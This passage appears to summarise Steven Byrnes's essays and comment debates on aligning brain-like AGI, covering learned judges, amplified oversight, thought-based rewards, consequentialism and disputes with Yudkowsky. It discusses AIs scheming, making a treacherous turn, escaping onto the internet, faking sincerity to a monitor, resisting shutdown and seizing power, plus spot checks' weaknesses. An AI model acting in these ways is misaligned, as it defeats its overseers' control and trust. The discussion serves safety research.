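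This narrows the claim considerably. An AI that would escape if it could is a grave danger when it is much more capable than its supervisors, but supervisors may be able to get useful work from a weaker one.

The same commenter argued that developers reward actions over a limited period, so RL would not reinforce a grab for power whose benefits come years later. Byrnes replied that his ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan, which is longer than the child has been alive. DeepMind's MONA method shortens the period on purpose by rewarding each step for how promising an overseer judges it, rather than for its eventual outcome. Byrnes rejects it mainly because he thinks it would make the AI much less capable.

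Another proposal, which a commenter takes from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, is to train AIs to be so risk-averse that they prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. In the comments on his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what such an AI would do if a rogue ASI from another company threatened everyone, including the AI. In his toy example, rebelling and dealing with the threat alone has a 50% chance of success. If giving humans honest advice has no better chance, the AI should rebel however risk-averse it is, because failure is equally bad either way and a successful rebellion would gain the AI more. The commenter answered that the method is cheap enough for every company to adopt, in which case there might be no rogue ASI to stop.

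### Smarter judges and written principles

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* gave several reasons to trust learned judges. Judging work is often easier than producing it, and a judge can be as capable as the AI it judges, since developers already build both from LLMs. Learned classifiers also do well in practice, for instance at catching spam.

Byrnes replied that none of this helps with a treacherous turn. A judge can examine what an AI did, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI would copy itself onto the internet if it had a chance it has never had before. If the AI plans ahead and keeps learning, an equally capable judge would have to do the same toward good ends, so the judge would itself be an aligned AGI. People improved spam filters by noticing failures and fixing them, but that approach works only if people survive the first serious failure and can still fix it.

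Other commenters suggested an LLM judge that applies principles written in ordinary language, as in Anthropic's "constitutional AI". One of them thought this would solve the literal-genie problem until the AI became clever enough to find loopholes the judge couldn't see, which might not happen until the low end of ASI. Byrnes thinks his argument about classifiers still applies. The judge would give a treacherous turn a terrible score, but too late, and until then it would reward any misconduct it failed to notice. His reply addresses hidden misconduct, but it gives little reason to think that a judge with common sense would reward an AI for pausing Tetris, so written principles do seem to be a real improvement on literal code.

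One commenter expected a strong optimiser to exploit the vagueness of words, but someone in the exchange that followed pointed out that 500 lines of Python would have unintended optima too. Another doubted that programmers could encode something as complex as human values by hand. Byrnes thinks they don't need to, because he believes people's innate drives are fairly simple and much of the complexity comes from what people learn and think over a lifetime. A brain-like AGI could also learn and think in this way.

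### Would today's techniques carry over?

Greenblatt thinks today's techniques would mostly carry over to an AI built more like MuZero. He also expects no sudden jump in AI's abilities when the method changes, and notes that the move from MuZero to LLMs caused no great break in benchmark trends. He grants that developers did not move gradually from one to the other, but he thinks this was because MuZero's approach proved of little use for the tasks people cared about.

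Whether RLHF would help depends largely on whether developers would use LLMs as components. If they did, the KL penalty could still keep the system close to a pretrained model. Byrnes could reply that a penalty strong enough to preserve the LLM's good behaviour would also limit what RL could add. If developers started from random weights, as Byrnes expects, the penalty would have no good behaviour to preserve.

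Byrnes has four doubts about relying on interpretability. Some knowledge may be too hard to describe, such as a charismatic salesperson's thousands of unspoken rules of thumb. Even if researchers could understand one entry in an AGI's model of the world through careful study, there would be millions more. The AGI would also keep changing as it learned, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to look again. Meanwhile, a less careful competitor would let its own AGI run at full speed. Byrnes does not oppose interpretability, and his own plan may depend on it.

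Byrnes also does not expect much from practising on intermediate systems, which one commenter gave as a reason to build AGI from LLMs. He says he does not know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, so the lack of a scheming, slightly subhuman AI to experiment on is not what holds him back. But researchers could use such an AI to test his claim that "don't get caught" wins out, which for brain-like AGI rests on argument and analogy.

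### Motives that drift

Even a good reward might not keep an AI's motives good. Evolution and science both advance by generating variations, selecting the ones that work, and building on those. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning this way indefinitely, changing its weights as it works. With new ideas, it would see new options and think about the world differently, so an AGI with good intentions today would in effect be a different AGI later. Researchers sometimes call this danger a "sharp left turn".

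His 2026 notes describe a dilemma that follows from this. Suppose an AI learns what honesty is from labelled examples. If it keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels are wrong, and the AI will learn the errors. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable. But he acknowledges that humanity would face the same problem without AGI, and he leans towards continued learning because people already live that way.

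### AIs that supervise other AIs

"Amplified oversight" means using weaker but trustworthy AIs to check stronger ones. Byrnes doubts that suitable AIs would exist to begin with. He trusts LLMs well enough but thinks they aren't competent enough to make a huge difference. One commenter suggested starting with a human who isn't scheming, then using each aligned AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to his July post but had other reasons for rejecting the plan.

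Supervising a stronger AI might corrupt the supervisor. If the stronger AI's motives shift as it discovers new options and concepts, the supervisor's may shift too, because it has to learn the same things to follow what the stronger AI is doing.

He also doubts that spot checks would work. Suppose an AI has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. Each decision depends on everything it has learned about the business, so a supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand cannot tell whether it is sound without redoing most of the project. The supervisor could follow the project from the start, but then it would learn everything the stronger AI learned, and the risk of corruption would return. That risk is hard to judge. Human auditors who learn how a fraud works seldom take up fraud, but they have human social drives, and nobody knows how to give an AI anything equivalent.

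### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's own research aims to fill that gap with rewards that depend partly on what an AI is thinking. He says people already have such rewards. For example, someone feels pleased as soon as they realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, even though nothing around them has changed.

In another example, an all-powerful being offers Byrnes a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would feel bad. An AGI with a behaviourist reward would have nothing similar to stop it.

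Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain learns to detect other people from faces, voices and touch, and that this detector updates only when a person is present. At other times it would still respond to thoughts about people but not learn. This would explain why compassion for people far away never wears off, even when harming them would have no consequences for the person who did it. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the reward function with the equivalent of "dozens-to-hundreds of lines" of readable Python code.

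A reward that depends on an AI's thoughts can still be unsafe. Curiosity is such a reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. A commenter pointed out that an AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, so an imperfect reward of this kind might also teach it to "follow rules unless you can get away with it." Byrnes partly agreed and said he hoped to write more about when his pessimistic argument fails.

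In December 2025, Byrnes called for a field of "reward function design". He says a 300-page RL textbook typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He sees the same neglect in neuroscience related to AI, where hardly anyone studies the reward function. A commenter added that LLM researchers mostly study the few RL methods already in use, rather than trying different reward functions to see what they do.

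In his 2026 notes, written after four months of work on applying these ideas to AGI, Byrnes concentrates on two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you, and over time it develops into pride. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, so he wants Approval Reward to add honesty and respect for what people want. He worries that the AGI might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or that its honesty might depend on a chance of getting caught and disappear once it was far more powerful than people. It would also need outcome-based goals, which might eventually overwhelm its pride in behaving well.

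Byrnes tentatively thinks that pride can survive a great imbalance of power if it develops in the right way. An AGI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to flatter and deceive that person. He would rather start with an AGI that hates being confused and hope that it comes to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. This "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" would study the danger from ASI and advise people what to do. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he prefers it because the others seem even worse.

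Much of the plan is missing. Programmers would need to connect the reward to the AGI's concepts of human emotions, and Byrnes leans towards using interpretability to find them, which brings back his dilemma about when to stop updating. He does not know how strong Sympathy Reward should be, or exactly how a dislike of confusion turns into pride in honesty. He also has no list of the plan's assumptions with a way to test each one. He plans to study personality next, to learn how differences in innate drives lead some adults to care about the truth and others to tell people what they want to hear.

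## Why Byrnes is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky

Byrnes expects his own plan to fail, but he is more hopeful about research than Yudkowsky is. According to *Transcript* (2026), by the LessWrong user gustaf, Yudkowsky said in an August 2026 debate that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". His opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can do, so it allows that a solution exists. Byrnes notes that Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues that technical alignment is impossible.

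In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to their different views on how an AI would get its drives, whether it would care only about outcomes, and how precisely its makers would have to set its goals.

### Who chooses the drives

Yudkowsky often compares AI training to human evolution. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it gave people drives such as hunger and sexual desire, and those drives shaped what each person came to want over a lifetime. People can therefore want things that do nothing for their genes, such as sex with contraception. Byrnes counts two steps between evolution and human behaviour, and has the strong impression that Yudkowsky expects two steps in AI as well.

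Byrnes expects only one step, rather than two, at which an AI can depart from what its designers wanted, because programmers would write the learning algorithm and the reward function themselves. The reward function plays the part of innate drives, so programmers could read and edit those drives. But the remaining step is unsolved, because nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

Byrnes says only that one step is "probably better" than two, and there is good reason for caution. In a comment on the June 2026 post *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, a reader raised Paul Christiano's point that the quirks of evolution that kept humans from being maximally ruthless might have counterparts in machine learning. Byrnes replied that evolution in effect searched over reward functions, in an environment where niceness was an advantage. That search is the extra step,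 and it produced the only known example of what he is looking for.

Programmers could imitate evolution by training many AGIs with different reward functions and keeping the nicest, but Byrnes thinks this would cost too much. He expects them to tune at most a handful of numbers in a reward function they have otherwise designed. The cost looks less forbidding by his own estimates, which imply that a thousand training runs would take about as much computation as GPT-4 did, though evolution had far more than a thousand tries. He also mentions a difficulty that seems more serious, which is that an AGI that is nice in the programmers' tests would also have to be nice in a world that ASI had transformed.

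### Outcomes and histories

A consequentialist preference, in Byrnes's sense, is about the state of the world after the agent has finished acting, usually long after. A pure consequentialist maximises the expected value of u(final state), so it does not care how that state comes about. Other agents maximise u(history), where a history is the whole sequence of states and actions, so they can also care about what happens on the way, such as whether they lie to anyone. An "impure" consequentialist wants certain outcomes but has other preferences too, as people do.

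Byrnes strongly expects ASI to have some consequentialist preferences, which he sees as the source of both its power and its danger.

Byrnes gives the example of an ASI that wants a particular person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to imprison the person somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over later. An ASI that wanted the person to keep power throughout could not do this, and would presumably let the person correct it.

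Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imprisonment plan has a 99% chance of leaving the person in power at the end. Obeying the person has a 60% chance of keeping them in power throughout, and otherwise they lose it for good. If u(final state) is 1 when the person ends up in power and 0 otherwise, imprisonment scores 0.99 and obedience scores 0.60. If u(history) is 1 only when the person is in power at every moment, imprisonment scores 0 and obedience still scores 0.60.

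Byrnes calls his example a toy and does not propose it as a goal for a real AI. An ASI with this goal might, for instance, refuse to let the person retire.

### Why "it maximises utility" predicts nothing by itself

Yudkowsky has argued in "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function will defeat its own purposes. In one of his examples, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent to swap a pizza for one they prefer. After three swaps, the diner has the original pizza and three cents less.

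Byrnes's counterexample is an obnoxious restaurant customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. To that customer, the swaps may be worth the three cents. They are self-defeating only if the customer cares about nothing except pizza and money.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising utility in the same way. If the history produced by an agent's actions is given a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0, the agent has maximised utility. The theory therefore rules something out only if there is a limit on what the utility function can depend on. If it depends only on the final pizza and the money left, no function fits the diner's choices. If it depends only on the distant future, we can predict that the agent will probably seek resources and resist being switched off. Byrnes concludes that an argument from coherence to pure consequentialism is circular.

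### Would the other preferences disappear?

Byrnes also answers three other arguments for expecting pure consequentialism. One is that purely consequentialist AIs would outcompete the rest. He expects a single ASI to take control before competition could matter, and thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, but Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million fast, telepathic copies of him could prevent any rival from ever existing. This answer depends on a sudden leap to ASI, which Byrnes expects. If many AIs of similar ability coexisted for years, as they might in Greenblatt's slower scenario, competition between them could still favour the ruthless ones.

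A second argument concerns competition between preferences within a single AI. As the AI reflects on what it wants, its preferences about outcomes might override the others. Byrnes thinks this is "probably wrong, or at least overstated", though he is not certain. He objects to treating "optimization pressure" as a force acting on the AI from outside, because an ASI would optimise only what it wanted to optimise. He also objects to picturing the other preferences as rules that an AI obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all their intelligence into it. Humans can keep a mixture of preferences for a lifetime, but nobody has seen whether a mind that keeps redesigning itself would do the same.

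Byrnes worries most about the argument from training. Training selects for high reward, and an AI that pursued only reward would get the most of it, so better training methods should produce AIs that come closer to pursuing only reward. Byrnes considers this problem "real and scary" for brain-like AGI, because RL programmers normally use behaviourist rewards. He thinks the brain avoids this problem by rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour, and that a solution therefore probably exists.

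Byrnes expects ruthless ASI because of the kinds of reward functions that programmers now know how to write. He denies that intelligence itself requires ruthlessness, so he can still defend impure consequentialism. If nobody finds a better reward function, he and Yudkowsky predict much the same outcome.

### What Yudkowsky has claimed

Jeremy Gillen, who had commented on a draft of the post, objected that Yudkowsky had never stated the view Byrnes attributed to him, that AIs will care only about the distant future. Gillen said that none of the texts Byrnes linked to makes this claim, and that he knew nobody who believed it even of rational people, who sometimes spend money on immediate pleasures such as theme parks.

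Byrnes pointed to Yudkowsky's essay on coherence, which discusses whether an AI would be visibly "shooting itself in the foot". An observer could not tell without assuming what the AI cared about, so Byrnes thought that Yudkowsky had either made that assumption without saying so or made a mistake. Gillen reread the essay and found that Yudkowsky usually makes the goal clear. Yudkowsky states it outright in an example about a hospital, and it is obvious in one about pizza. He also says that wanting to feel certain while making a decision, which is a preference about the process, is not mathematically improper.

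Gillen seems to be right about the texts. MIRI's *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that ASI is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior", partly because such behaviour is useful and companies are trying to produce it. An AI could behave that way and also care about how it reaches its goals. But Byrnes has some reason to complain that Yudkowsky's readers get the wrong impression, since Gillen admitted to misreading Yudkowsky on this topic for a year or two.

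Byrnes remained unconvinced but added a caveat to the post, where he now also asks why "someone" might expect pure consequentialism. He later said he had stopped making the claim about Yudkowsky. Gillen agreed that advanced AIs would probably be impure consequentialists. Pure consequentialism is therefore a doubtful explanation of Yudkowsky's pessimism, and the remaining question is whether an AI's better preferences would survive as it changed.

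### Would an AI pass its integrity on?

Gillen doubted that an AI's preferences about its own actions would carry over to its successors. An AI that wants there to be more human lives has a reason to build successors that want the same, but an AI that objects only to committing murder itself does not, because a successor's murders would not be its own. He compared the second AI to a person who finds picking up insects disgusting but is happy for somebody else to do it. Gillen thought such preferences would need extra machinery to reach a successor, and that self-modification is a similar process. He also argued that even an AI that sincerely follows a rule will look for ways to achieve its other goals without breaking it, and that others may see these as loopholes.

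Byrnes answered that some preferences about histories do carry over to an AI's successors. An AI that wants the world to keep a certain property continuously, as in his example about power, has a reason to build successors that protect that property. He suggested that wanting to be a good friend might carry over too, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend.

Greenblatt proposed replacing disgust with integrity. He imagined an AI that truly values honesty and loyalty. Its developers ask it to build a successor with the same values, and to admit it if it would not really try. Greenblatt thinks such an AI would either do the job or say that it wouldn't, and would not want to search for loopholes. Gillen accepted this given those assumptions, but said nobody knows how to build values that stay intact as an AI becomes more intelligent and gains new options.

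Greenblatt answered that developers could test an AI for integrity as long as it was not scheming, though he still saw a substantial chance of catastrophe. This hope is reasonable for an LLM that has absorbed a human idea of integrity. It is much weaker for brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to scheme by default, in which case the tests would reveal little.

Another commenter wanted Byrnes to write down a utility function. The commenter argued that without one, it is easy to imagine the AI putting honesty first in one situation and results first in another, and so to wrongly believe that a proposal works. The commenter added that developers could not simply switch between two utility functions, because whichever function was active would give the AI a reason to rewrite its code to keep that function active. The commenter also suspected that a function with all the desired properties would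 be complicated, so an AI would be unlikely to learn it.

Suppose the ASI in the imprisonment example gets 1 point if the person ends up in power and λ more points if the person has power throughout. Imprisonment scores 0.99 and obedience scores 0.60 + 0.60λ, so the ASI obeys only if λ is more than 0.65. If the final outcome becomes a hundred times as important, λ has to exceed 65. Giving an AI some concern for how it acts is therefore not enough, because a sufficiently important outcome can outweigh that concern.

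Byrnes agreed that he had no concrete function to offer and might get stuck if he tried to write one. He did not accept that talking about utility functions would settle anything, because a utility function can include any preference.

### How narrow is the target?

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both mainly expect a badly misaligned AI. But if developers avoided that, Byrnes thinks they would have more acceptable goals to choose from than Yudkowsky does. An ASI that ruled forever according to its own preferences would need almost exactly the right ones. An impure consequentialist could instead set up a "Long Reflection", a period in which people work out what they want, and then defer to the result. It could also gain power and hand it to a person or institution. Byrnes admits that this might end in permanent dictatorship, though perhaps not extinction.

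These options depend on his view of consequentialism. If an ASI only wanted the world to end up as the reflection recommended, it could steer people towards recommending something easy. So it would also have to care that people reached their conclusions freely.

Byrnes's other reason is that he thinks "goodness of the future" is a somewhat incoherent idea, without a well-defined scale on which a slightly wrong goal would score badly. Carlsmith (2025) gives a different argument against the view that an AI's values must be almost exactly right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, developers may not need to give an AI human values at all.

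### Sympathy for both sides

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, published on 12 June 2026, Byrnes argues that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about ASI, and that people who study LLMs have good reasons to think existing alignment techniques are adequate now and may remain so. He thinks both can be true because LLMs will not become ASI.

Byrnes's main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they bring LLMs into an argument about ASI. He also thinks their hopes of delaying ASI are mostly futile, although he is glad they are trying. He suspects they exaggerate how hard the missing technical idea is to find, but acknowledges he has not found it.

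Even if LLMs were relevant, Byrnes does not think they would support such certainty. He mocks the idea that an LLM's "true core of intelligence" might come together and wake up. Yudkowsky sometimes compares an LLM to an actress playing characters. Byrnes thinks this comparison overlooks how directly pretraining turns human text into behaviour. Today's models are nice in some contexts and hostile or strange in others. He thinks this supports the claim that there may be scheming in future, but not that there definitely will be unless someone makes a breakthrough.

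A commenter thought that enough reinforcement learning on tasks could produce an LLM capable of a takeover. Byrnes replied that to show this was inevitable, one would have to rule out every known remedy, and companies had not yet tried the obvious ones. He said they could fix training environments that reward cheating, limit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or follow it with another round of training in which conscientious experts spend hours judging each output. He had no strong opinion on whether these would be enough.

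*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) reviews a year of misbehaviour by AI agents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents. These incidents make serious misalignment in LLMs more plausible than it was in June, but they do not show that the remedies on Byrnes's list would have failed.

Byrnes's main objection to LLM researchers is that their work has little bearing on ASI, though he is happy for them to make the world wiser before somebody invents it. He also thinks they ignore what their own forecasts require, since many expect LLMs to keep building on their own new knowledge without human help but don't explain how. Byrnes argues that any method would bring back the problem from his sealed-box example, where long training towards an objective wears away the niceness learned from human text.

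One commenter disputed his description of these researchers, saying that most who worry about severe misalignment expect it to arise naturally and to be at least moderately hard to prevent. Byrnes changed "probably" to "often" in a sentence saying they would blame causes such as carelessness or bad actors. Another commenter pointed out that some people doubt today's techniques will work on ASI and hope to use the best AI they can still align to find better techniques. Byrnes called that an active but separate debate, because many LLM researchers would not accept that a breakthrough is necessary.
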